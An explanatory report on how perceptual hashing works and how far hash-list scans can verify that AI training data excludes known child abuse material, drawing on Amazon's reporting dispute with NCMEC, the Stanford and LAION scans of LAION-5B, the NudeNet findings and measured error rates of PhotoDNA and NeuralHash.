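# Can perceptual hashing support verifiable claims about what a model was trained on?

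## What is a perceptual hash, and what could it show about training data?

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, a video or a sound recording. Content that looks or sounds alike gets equal or nearby fingerprints, so a computer can recognise a photograph after someone has resized, compressed or lightly edited it. Perceptual hashes have been in use since the early 2000s. Some services use them to find copyrighted songs and clips. Their main use today is against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Online platforms compare the fingerprints of uploaded pictures with those of known abuse images.

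AI training data poses a related problem. Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, pictures and other media, much of it scraped from the web, and outsiders usually cannot inspect these collections. If a company says it kept certain illegal or hazardous material out, outsiders have little to go on except its word. Fingerprints could provide a check, because someone could compare those of the banned material with those of the training data without anyone having to look at the pictures. How much this comparison proves depends partly on how the fingerprints work and partly on facts about the data that fingerprints cannot establish.

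### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a hash, and always produces the same hash for the same file. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator, divides hash functions into two kinds, cryptographic and perceptual, which behave in nearly opposite ways.

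Two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical, so cryptographic hashes are excellent for finding exact copies. They can't be used to find near copies, because changing even one pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash (the avalanche effect).

Near copies are very common. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, describe how abuse images change as people share them. Someone adds a watermark or text, or the service that carries the file converts it to another format. Investigators had long matched files by cryptographic hashes such as MD5 and SHA-1, and each time this fails on a picture the police already hold, somebody has to look at it again. The paper conservatively estimates that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year within Australian law enforcement alone.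 Pictures on the open web are altered in similar ways, so a training collection is likely to contain altered copies as well as exact ones.

A perceptual hash function is designed to avoid the avalanche effect. It works on the picture as a viewer would see it, rather than on the bytes of the file, and gives similar pictures similar hashes. This design can produce a false match, where two different pictures get nearby hashes, or a missed copy, where a copy of a picture gets a hash far from the original's. As of 2022, Ofcom knew of no perceptual hash function that was free of both errors.

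### How matching works

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the steps that most perceptual hash functions share. The software first normalises the image by scaling it to a fixed size, such as 360 by 360 pixels, putting the pixel values on a common scale and often discarding colour. This step alone removes many differences between copies, so a large and a small version of one photograph come out nearly the same. The software then extracts features, such as the average brightness of each region, the strength of the edges, or the output of a neural network. Finally, it converts those features into a string of bits or a list of numbers, which is the hash.

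To compare two hashes, the software measures the distance between them. For strings of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the strings differ. For lists of numbers, it is often the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the lists when they are treated as points. Two hashes count as a match if the distance between them is no greater than a set threshold.

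In symbols, write H(x) for the hash of an item x, d for the distance and t for the threshold. Let L be a hash list, meaning a collection of hashes of known material. Then x matches the list if L contains at least one hash h for which

d(H(x), h) ≤ t.

Raising the threshold t catches more altered copies but also flags more pictures that aren't copies. Ofcom notes that the right balance depends on the setting, since a false match does more damage than a missed copy in some uses and less in others.

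A small example of the average hash, one of the simplest designs, uses sixteen bits. The software shrinks a greyscale picture to 4 by 4 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The average of the sixteen values below is 113.75. Each pixel brighter than the average becomes a 1 and every other pixel becomes a 0.

```
 Grey values            Bits

 200  190   60   50     1 1 0 0
 180  170   70   40     1 1 0 0
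  90   80  160  150     0 0 1 1
  60   50  140  130     0 0 1 1
```

Read row by row, the hash is 1100 1100 0011 0011.

Now brighten the whole picture by adding 20 to every pixel. The average also rises by 20, to 133.75, so every pixel stays on the same side of it and all sixteen bits stay as they were. The distance between the two hashes is 0. A cryptographic hash of the brightened file would have nothing in common with the original one. (If the brightening is so strong that some pixels hit pure white and can rise no further, the argument no longer holds exactly, and a bit may flip.)

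Adding a small bright mark to the bottom left corner of the original picture changes that pixel from 60 to 200 and raises the average to 122.5. Only the marked pixel crosses the average, so the hash becomes 1100 1100 0011 1011. One bit has flipped, so the Hamming distance is 1, and the edited picture still matches with a threshold of 2.

The same sixteen bits also show both kinds of error. Flipping the original picture left to right changes every bit, so the distance is 16, the largest possible, although a person would recognise the picture at once. Conversely, any picture with bright top left and bottom right quarters and two dark ones gets the same hash as the original, whatever it depicts. Of the 65,536 possible sixteen-bit hashes, 137 lie within distance 2 of any given one, so a hash picked at random would match about once in 480 tries. Functions in real use produce much longer hashes,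 partly for this reason.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Ofcom sorts perceptual hash functions for images into three families. Some divide the picture into squares, some break it down into waves, and some run it through a neural network. The best-known functions include one from each family.

In 2009, Microsoft announced PhotoDNA, which Microsoft Research had created and Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, had developed further (Microsoft, 2009). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of CSAM, had found that many of the same images kept circulating, and offenders could escape exact matching by resizing an image or adding a small mark. According to Microsoft, PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into a grid of small squares and gives each square a number. The hash is 1152 bits long. Engineers chose the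 features by hand, and PhotoDNA uses no neural network. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm and requires users to sign a licence. Researchers such as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel have therefore studied it by running pictures through leaked code and recording the resulting hashes.

PDQ is the open counterpart, with code released in August 2019 by Facebook, now Meta. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) credits an older public design called pHash as the inspiration, though Facebook wrote PDQ from scratch. PDQ is also hand-built, and its hash has 256 bits. It relies mainly on the discrete cosine transform, a standard operation that describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. In simplified form, PDQ produces a 16 by 16 grid of wave strengths and writes a 1 for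 each strength above the median and a 0 for the rest. Half the bits of an ordinary picture's hash are therefore ones, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of places. PDQ also computes a quality score, which warns when a picture is too uniform for its hash to be useful.

Dalins and colleagues report that two PDQ hashes picked at random should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, and that PDQ's makers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. If the bits behaved like fair coin tosses, the distance between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of about 8, and 30 would be some twelve standard deviations below the average. This is a best case, because pictures of one genre share a layout, as passport photos do with a head and shoulders against a flat background. Dalins and colleagues found that within such groups, some bits were more likely to be 0 or more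 likely to be 1. The actual error rates can only be found by measuring them on real pictures.

NeuralHash belongs to the neural-network family. Apple presented it in 2021 as part of a plan to detect known CSAM among photos bound for iCloud. A convolutional neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers. A second step reduces that list to 96 bits, each recording which side of a fixed dividing plane the list falls on. Apple wanted similar pictures to have identical hashes. Its *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photograph and its black-and-white version with the same NeuralHash value. Apple withdrew the plan after critics objected on privacy and security grounds, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that the function is still present on Apple devices.

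Hashes from different functions are not comparable. Someone with a list of PhotoDNA hashes can check a training collection only by computing PhotoDNA hashes of that collection, which requires access to PhotoDNA. Ofcom knew of no way to convert a list from one function to another without the original files, and whoever keeps the list may have deleted those files or may have no legal right to hold them.

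All three functions also fingerprint a whole picture without identifying what is in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A hash list can therefore help find copies of particular pictures in training data, but it cannot find every picture of a particular subject.

Similar methods exist for video and audio. PhotoDNA for Video samples frames and hashes each one, and Facebook published a video hashing function called TMK+PDQF together with PDQ. Music services identify songs by audio fingerprints.

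### What an exclusion claim asserts

An exclusion claim is a developer's statement that specified material was not in a model's training data. The developer is the company or group that trains the model. The verifier is the outside party that checks the claim, such as an auditor or a regulator.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions, classes this sort of check as verification, which tries to confirm or refute a definite claim. It distinguishes verification from assessment, which might set out to discover what a given model learned from. The paper also distinguishes data that breaks a law or an ethical principle simply by being in the dataset from data that does harm through what the model learns from it, such as false statements about vaccines that later turn up in its answers. Hash lists suit the first kind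 much better, since the verifier can specify the forbidden items in advance. The paper mentions audio and video fingerprinting as one approach for cases where the checker has access to the data.

Suppose a developer submits hashes of its training data, and the verifier finds that none lies within distance t of any hash on a hash list. Let M be the forbidden material, D the data the developer offers for checking, and T all the data actually used in training. The claim to be verified is that T contains no copy of anything in M. This follows from the comparison only if four conditions all hold.

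1. The hash list covers the material. Every item in M needs an entry in L, because a picture that nobody has listed cannot match.
2. Altered copies still match. If T holds a cropped or recompressed version of a listed picture, its hash must stay within the threshold.
3. The hashes come from the real data. The developer must have computed them from every item in D, with the right function, and must have submitted them unchanged.
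4. The developer trained the model on D and on nothing else, so that D and T are the same.

The first condition depends on the organisations that keep the lists. Ofcom reported in 2022 that NCMEC's list held over five million hashes of known CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had over a million, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry consortium, had at least 320,000 hashes of terrorist and extremist material. No shared list existed for many other kinds of harmful content, such as fraudulent advertisements. The verifier also has to trust much of a list, because where possessing the originals is a crime, hardly anyone can check what an entry stands for or whether it belongs there.

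Perceptual hashing is designed to meet the second condition, but how well it does so depends on the hash function, the matching threshold and the kind of edit. Edits made on purpose to escape a match are harder to handle than changes that happen in ordinary use.

The hash itself doesn't help with the third, because it is a string of bits that carries no proof of which file it came from. A dishonest developer could leave out the hashes most likely to match, or replace them with hashes of harmless photos, and a verifier who received only the strings could not tell. An honest developer can also submit an incomplete set, for example if its software silently skips files it cannot open. Either the verifier has to control the computation in some way, or the developer has to prove that it was done as described.

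The fourth condition covers more than one large scrape, because developers usually train a model in stages, with a broad collection first and smaller, more specialised datasets afterwards. An exclusion claim about the finished model applies to all of these datasets, so checking only the first collection leaves the later ones unchecked.

If any one of the conditions fails, the comparison can find no matches even though the claim is false, and the verifier can't distinguish that result from one where the claim is true. An empty hash list would also produce no matches. But one confirmed match in data the developer trained on refutes the claim, even if the list is incomplete. Each match has to be confirmed because it could be false. Checking a billion pictures against five million hashes means comparing five quadrillion pairs, and at that scale even a very low error rate per pair can flag pictures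 in a dataset with no true matches.

### Two separate questions

The distinction between the first three conditions and the fourth corresponds to one between two of the example research questions that Reuel and colleagues list about verifying training data. One is how to verify that a dataset has certain properties, or that it does or does not include certain information. The other is how to verify that a model was or was not trained on a given dataset.

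Showing what a dataset contains and showing that a model was trained on it require separate evidence. Reuel and colleagues call it "insufficient" for a developer to demonstrate that a dataset holds no harmful or copyrighted material, because the developer may have trained the model on a different dataset from the one the checkers examined. Conversely, a regulator could have perfect proof that a model came from a certain dataset and still not know what the dataset contains.

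A perceptual hash list can help show that a collection is free of known material, within the limits of the list and the threshold, but it cannot show which collection produced the model. Protocols that address the second question are called Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer uses them to convince a verifier which data produced a given set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Reuel and colleagues treat both questions as open, and also ask how anyone can find problematic data without full access to the dataset. Most verifiers lack that access, since developers have commercial and privacy reasons to keep their data closed.

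### A proposal from copyright

*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) recommends perceptual hashing as one of a series of copyright filters that a developer would apply before training starts. The developer would first limit what its web crawlers may collect and check that the site offering a work owns it. It would then use perceptual hashes to compare scraped images and videos with databases of protected works, including to catch slightly modified copies. For text, other software would look for the names of authors, titles and publishers, and machine-learning classifiers would then try to separate protected writing from the public domain. The developer would also record where all the data came from and keep comparing it with copyright registers as new works appear.

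Kyrychenko and colleagues observe that platforms such as YouTube and Facebook already match uploads in this way, and that AI companies could in theory do the same with billions of scraped files. They find "little evidence of systematic implementation". They suggest that the reasons are the cost of computation, gaps in the databases and doubt about whether training on a protected picture infringes copyright. These are plausible guesses, but the finding is limited because a developer that filters its data without disclosing it would leave no evidence. Kyrychenko and colleagues also did not build the pipeline they propose or measure how much infringing material it would catch.

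An exclusion claim is also harder to make about copyrighted work than about CSAM. A match can show that a picture in the training data is a copy of a protected work, but not whether the developer had a licence or a legal exception applied. CSAM cannot be licensed, so a confirmed match is enough to disprove the claim.

The proposal deals mainly with the first two conditions, the list's coverage and the recognition of altered copies. For the other two, Kyrychenko and colleagues mostly describe what is missing. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to document how they filter their data but don't have to submit the filtering to an independent audit, so evidence of compliance comes largely from the developers themselves. If a developer says it ran perceptual hashing over its collection, auditors have no standard way to establish that it applied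 the filter correctly or that the filter worked.

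## What have scans of training data with hash lists found?

Scans with hash lists have found known abuse images in web data. In the two largest cases, they found a few thousand among billions of items. Amazon scanned data it was about to use for training and published some of the results. Researchers and child-protection organisations have scanned open datasets, which anyone could download at the time. Outsiders could check far more about the open datasets than about Amazon's data.

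### Amazon's scan of public web data

US law requires online services to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Amazon about its 2025 reports. Amazon (2026) replied on 22 April that it scans public web data for known CSAM before using the data to build its foundation models. In 2025 the scan flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed them all from the data and reported them to NCMEC before any human review. Reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

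About 0.4% of the flags were therefore right, or one in 251. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon gives the same counts and adds that it scanned "billions" of pieces of content, without an exact number. Nobody outside the company can work out the error rate per item without that number. As an illustration, suppose Amazon scanned two billion items. The share it wrongly flagged would then be

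1,093,671 ÷ 2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.055%,

or roughly one item in 1,800. If it scanned ten billion, the figure would be about one in 9,100.

Amazon's scan made an error on only one item in 1,800, yet 99.6% of its flags were wrong because CSAM is very rare in web data. In the two-billion illustration, the confirmed images make up about one item in 457,000, so even rare mistakes on harmless items far outnumber the correct matches. If Amazon had cut its false matches a hundredfold without losing any true ones, it would still have had about 10,900 false matches beside 4,376 true ones, and 71% of its flags would still have been wrong.

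The 4,376 confirmed items are the ones the scan caught, so they set a minimum for the known CSAM in the data. Amazon has not published any estimate of how many copies of listed images the scan missed.

Amazon's letter and transparency report also leave out the hash function, the hash list and the threshold. A spokesperson told Bloomberg News that an automatic tool had used hashing and an "over-inclusive threshold" to compare the content with a database of known abuse material. The mention of a threshold suggests a perceptual hash, because cryptographic hashes either match or don't. It doesn't show which perceptual hash was used, so the figures can't serve as an error rate for PhotoDNA or any other function.

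A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset. In the two-billion illustration, Amazon threw away about 0.05% of its data to lower the risk of keeping an abuse image. The false matches became a serious problem because Amazon also reported every one of them to NCMEC.

### The dispute over Amazon's reports

Bloomberg first reported the story in January 2026, in an article The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, which receives these reports, told Bloomberg that Amazon had given almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC couldn't trace it or have it taken down, and McNulty called the reports "inactionable". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*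 (2026), NCMEC told Congress that law enforcement couldn't act on any of the 1.1 million reports.

Amazon's spokesperson defended the high share of false positives as necessary to avoid missing anything. The company also argued that it lacked the details NCMEC wanted because the data came from third parties. Amazon said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up a separate reporting channel for training data. The channel was meant to keep these reports from diluting Amazon's other reports.

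The defence of the threshold is reasonable for the training data, but someone still has to sort a million flags, and NCMEC had no means of doing it. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash value, and that it had learned about the false positives only the week before. She published this account in an update to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon later reviewed the flagged items itself and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed ones where it had them, so at least some of the missing information existed or could be recovered.

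The thin reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for very different reasons. Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and it later told Bloomberg that none concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the reports therefore came from a hash scan. The Times corrected the story a day later. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction mentioned attempts to create such images but still omitted the scanning of training data.

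Even Pfefferkorn treated all 380,000 reports as known CSAM in her first version of the letter. She added the news about false positives a day later, and Amazon's April figures then showed that nearly all of the year's flags had been wrong. A verifier who receives only the number of hash matches could also mistake it for a count of abuse images.

NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI over the whole year, including 1.1 million from Amazon, according to *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Other companies sent more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data. That number is hard to reconcile with the "handful of reports" from other companies that NCMEC had described to Bloomberg two months earlier.

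People at Amazon now review matches from the public web before the company reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), which summarises a letter NCMEC sent in August. The reports also include the files and their source addresses. Amazon says its improved pipeline substantially reduces the false positive rate, but it has not published a new rate.

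### The Stanford scan of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an open dataset that LAION, a German nonprofit, built from a crawl of the web. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The dataset consists of about 5.8 billion links to pictures, each with a caption and other data, such as a score for how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. The pictures themselves are not included, so anyone training a model on the dataset has to download them from the links.

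David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harm, searched it for CSAM. He combined PhotoDNA with cryptographic hashes, a search for similar pictures and machine-learning classifiers (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). He explained the steps in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

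The work began in September 2023 with an outside tip, which produced no matches. Thiel's team then picked the links most likely to lead to CSAM, based on captions and explicitness scores, and submitted them to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. The service fetched each image and compared its hash with those of known material, so the team never had to download or view the images. Thiel recalls that the service accepted five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to search selectively.

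PhotoDNA matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may lawfully examine such images. Its staff removed false matches and pictures of people whose age they could not determine. The team then searched for pictures similar to the confirmed ones by comparing numbers that a neural network had computed to represent what each picture shows. Pictures with similar numbers share a theme but are not necessarily copies, and the team ran them through PhotoDNA as well.

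MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA first found 27 matches in one part of the dataset. Searching around those matches turned up 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. Of these, 88 matched, representing 43 different images, some repeated up to eight times. About one in 22 of the live candidates was a match, which is a high rate for a dataset in which known CSAM is rare.

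NCMEC gave the team access to a database of cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with exact fingerprints already stored in LAION's data. The team also used a classifier to look for abuse images that weren't on any list, and C3P checked the top results. In all, the team identified at least 1,008 instances of CSAM. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that C3P confirmed matches "where possible".

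About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead, so the team couldn't hash those pictures with PhotoDNA. A developer who downloaded the pictures before the links died may have trained on them. If the dead links had led to CSAM as often as the live ones, the true total would have been about 43% higher than the team's count. Thiel expected them to have done so more often, since hosts try to take such material down. He told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what the team had found. He knew the data well but had no way to test this estimate.

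### The cleaned re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. LAION (2024) reports in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that the cleaning used exact matching with cryptographic hashes and no perceptual hashes.

In early 2023, LAION had computed cryptographic hashes of the original pictures to detect anyone swapping the picture behind a link. These hashes remained usable after links died, so LAION could check pictures no longer available to scan with PhotoDNA, without opening any links. But exact hashes miss altered copies. Thiel called exact matching "not the most desirable way" and suggested that an organisation holding all the images could compute perceptual hashes for a more thorough search.

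C3P supplied 14 million image hashes, which matched 1,129 links. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched 18 links, and Thiel's 3,114 matched 1,714. Some links matched more than one list. LAION removed 2,236 links in total, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study.

The two large lists, which hold 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, account for at most 1,147 of those links. At least 1,089, almost half, matched only Thiel's short list, which presumably came from files that his own searches had flagged. Without his list, LAION would have left these links in place. Some may lead to altered copies of images that the organisations had listed, and others to images that neither had listed. LAION doesn't report how many there are of each kind, so we can't tell from its figures how many of the missed links a perceptual hash would have caught.

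LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. LAION is right that many of the links were probably dead by 2024 and that nobody opened them to confirm what they led to. But the figure covers only exact matches to listed pictures, so it doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess. For the same reason, LAION overstates its case when it describes the new dataset as free of all CSAM known to its partners.

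Publishing the cleaned dataset also carried a risk, because anyone could compare it with the old version to find the removed links. Thiel had worried that this would amount to a directory of abuse images. To prevent that, LAION removed about 65 million other links whose explicitness scores and captions looked suspicious, so only about one in 29,000 of the removed links is among the 2,236 matches. People who hold the old version can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

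The new version does not fix models already trained on the old one. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for withdrawing the "tainted models" still in circulation.

### NIST's advice on filtering

LAION had tried to filter out such material before the first release, using keywords and a machine-learning model. It later concluded that filters like these were not reliable enough alone, and urged other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations. Stanford's researchers gave similar advice.

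*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests cleaning training data with classifiers trained on vetted examples, excluding websites known to host abuse material, or training only on vetted collections such as licensed stock photos. The report discusses hash lists separately, as a way to stop confirmed AI-generated abuse images from recirculating.

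NIST acknowledges that every automated classifier makes errors, and that a stricter one discards more harmless data, which can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. It also notes that vetted collections are expensive and may be too small for large image models. It warns that removing every abuse image may still not prevent a model from producing new ones, because the model can combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults. A claim that CSAM was excluded from the training data can therefore be true even if the model can generate CSAM.

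### The NudeNet dataset

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) later ran its own scan of NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to build software that detects nudity. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 pictures that C3P knew or suspected to be abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims.

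That is about one picture in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for the matches in LAION-5B. The rates aren't directly comparable, because NudeNet consists largely of the kind of material likely to include abuse images, and C3P also counted suspected and otherwise harmful images. C3P's task was also easier, because NudeNet is a collection of picture files, so dead links were not a problem, and C3P's staff could combine image matching with manual review. They looked only for material that C3P already knew about.

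The dataset had been available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The site removed the images after C3P sent a notice, but the removal doesn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

### What outsiders could check

| Scan | Material searched | Matching | Result | Who confirmed the matches |
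|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | "Billions" of public web items | Hashes of known CSAM, function not named | 1,098,047 flags, 4,376 confirmed | Amazon |
| Thiel, 2023 | Selected live links in LAION-5B, plus stored hashes | PhotoDNA and exact hashes, with other search tools | At least 1,008 instances | C3P, where possible |
| LAION, 2024 | Stored hashes of LAION-5B | Exact hashes | 2,236 links removed | Nobody opened the links |
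| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | More than 700,000 pictures in NudeNet | Image matching and manual review | Nearly 680 known or suspected images | C3P |

LAION-5B is the only one of these datasets that two separate parties scanned and reported on. LAION disagreed with Stanford about how to interpret the results, but when it ran its own comparison with longer hash lists, it found a number of matches of the same order of magnitude. Anyone with lawful access to a hash list can check Re-LAION-5B further, and could use perceptual hashes on the images whose links still work. Thiel told Hendrix that his team could do its analysis only because LAION had been open about the data.

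Amazon's data, hash list and threshold are all private. NCMEC couldn't verify any of the matches until Amazon changed its procedure and began sending the files. NCMEC can now judge whether the reported matches are real, but it still can't tell what the scan missed or whether Amazon scanned everything it later trained on. Outsiders have to trust Amazon that the remaining data is free of known CSAM.

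Other developers have disclosed even less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported possible CSAM to NCMEC. Meta said it scans too but didn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it searches its data and has not reported any CSAM from it. The Star's article doesn't describe these companies' hash lists or thresholds, so readers can't judge how strongly a lack of reports suggests that the data contains no CSAM.

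## How often do perceptual hashes err on ordinary images?

A scan that finds no matches is good evidence that copies are absent only if the hash function rarely misses them. For scanning to be practical, the function must also rarely flag the wrong pictures. Companies and public bodies have long quoted very low error rates for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. An independent test on photographs of faces found far more errors, but the two sets of figures often measure different things.

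### Published accuracy claims

The best-known figure for PhotoDNA, a false match rate of one in 50 billion, began as a design target. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid agreed in 2008 on four requirements for any such technology: it had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, recognise at least 99% of abuse images, and neither extract nor share identifiable content. When the host of the SafeToNet Foundation podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021) listed these criteria, Farid agreed that they had been "set up to fail".

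Farid repeated the number in written testimony to the US Congress in 2019, this time as an estimate of PhotoDNA's actual performance. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no explanation in the testimony of how he arrived at it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) still gives the number, describes it as based on testing, and cites Farid's testimony.

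ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, puts the likelihood of a false match at one in 10 billion. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) mentions an NCMEC claim of less than one in a trillion, with under 2% of copies missed, but suspects that the claim mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. A false-match rate per image means little without the length of the hash list, because each entry adds another chance of one.

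Apple put the chance of NeuralHash wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Apple (2021) explained the figure in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. It had compared 100 million harmless photographs with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. About 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. Apple then assumed a much worse rate of one false match per million images, and planned to act on an account only once it had 30 matches.

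*More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, explains that Apple assumed a photo library larger than any real customer's and chose the number of matches that reduced the risk of wrongly flagging an account to one in a trillion. If false matches occur independently, a threshold of 30 matches is cautious. At one false match per million photos, an account would need between five and six million photos before the risk reached one in a trillion.

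Apple's system is more accurate because it ignores the first 29 matches in an account. This safeguard doesn't work for training data, because a claim that the data excludes every listed picture is false if it contains even one.

### A test on 200,000 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, of KU Leuven, tested both functions in work for USENIX Security 2026. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA from the leaked code. Their main test set was CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They chose faces because these often appear in abuse images and are common in the photos on people's phones. For comparison, they hashed an equally large set of photographs without people. They also blurred the faces to various degrees, because makers of abuse images who want to hide the perpetrators are likely to blur them.

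Nobody altered a picture to fool the functions, so any match between two different faces arose by chance. The researchers looked for matches among all the pictures in a set and judged whether each matched pair looked alike. They counted unclear cases as correct matches. At least 4,629 of the celebrity photographs were duplicates or near-duplicates, and the researchers used these to measure how many copies the functions missed.

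### Why false matches come so early

NeuralHash's 96 bits allow about 8 × 10²⁸ different hashes. It may seem that a collection would have to be of roughly that size before two different pictures shared a hash. In fact, far fewer are needed, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. The 23 people form 253 pairs, and each pair is a chance for a match. In general, N hashes form

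N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. If P is the probability that two unrelated pictures get the same hash, the expected number of matching pairs is the number of pairs times P. For an ideal 96-bit hash, P is 2⁻⁹⁶, and the first match should come after roughly 2⁴⁸ hashes, or 281 trillion.

In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 exactly half the time, and no bit gives any information about another. A real hash may lack either property.

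Suppose that bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ. Two hashes agree on that bit with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², since both must have a 1 or both must have a 0. This is 0.5 for a bit that is 1 in half of pictures and 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of them. If the bits are independent, P is the product of these probabilities over all 96 bits, so a small increase in each one makes P much larger. If every bit were split 80 to 20, the first match would come after roughly 100 million hashes, compared with 281 trillion for evenly split bits.

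Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each bit of the hash was 1, using 30,000 pictures of each type. For photographs without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. This is a loose test, since a fair coin tossed 30,000 times would almost always land heads within one percentage point of 50%. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside the 35–65% range, and for heavily blurred faces 61 did. The uneven bits alone would make the first match among unblurred faces come sooner, after about 2⁴³·⁵ (12 trillion) hashes.

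Dependence between bits has a much larger effect. If the 96 bits came in pairs that always agreed, the hash would carry 48 bits of information, and the first match would come after about 17 million hashes. Two independent bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 agree about half the time. Among photographs without people, only 0.22% of bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. The share was 14% for faces and 48% for heavily blurred faces.

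The first false match among unblurred faces came after about 2¹⁶ hashes (some 70,000). Uneven bits explain only a small part of the drop from 2⁴⁸, so most of it must come from bits that vary together. Portraits share a layout, so a feature that changes one bit tends to change others.

PhotoDNA's values are also unevenly distributed. Its 1152 bits encode 144 numbers between 0 and 255, which describe the strength of edges in different parts of the picture. Steinebach found an average value of about 64 across 160,000 pictures, whereas an even distribution would average 127.5.

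### What the test found

For NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical hashes as matches. PhotoDNA requires a distance threshold, which Microsoft has never published, so they used Euclidean distances of 150 and 175, the ends of the range that earlier research recommended.

| Function and threshold | Pictures | False matches | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | Unblurred faces | 12 | 64.7% |
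| NeuralHash, identical hashes | Only the face blurred | 6 | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | Heavily blurred | 270 | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 150 | Unblurred faces | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 175 | Unblurred faces | 32 | 17.8% |
| Both functions | No people | 0 | Not measured |

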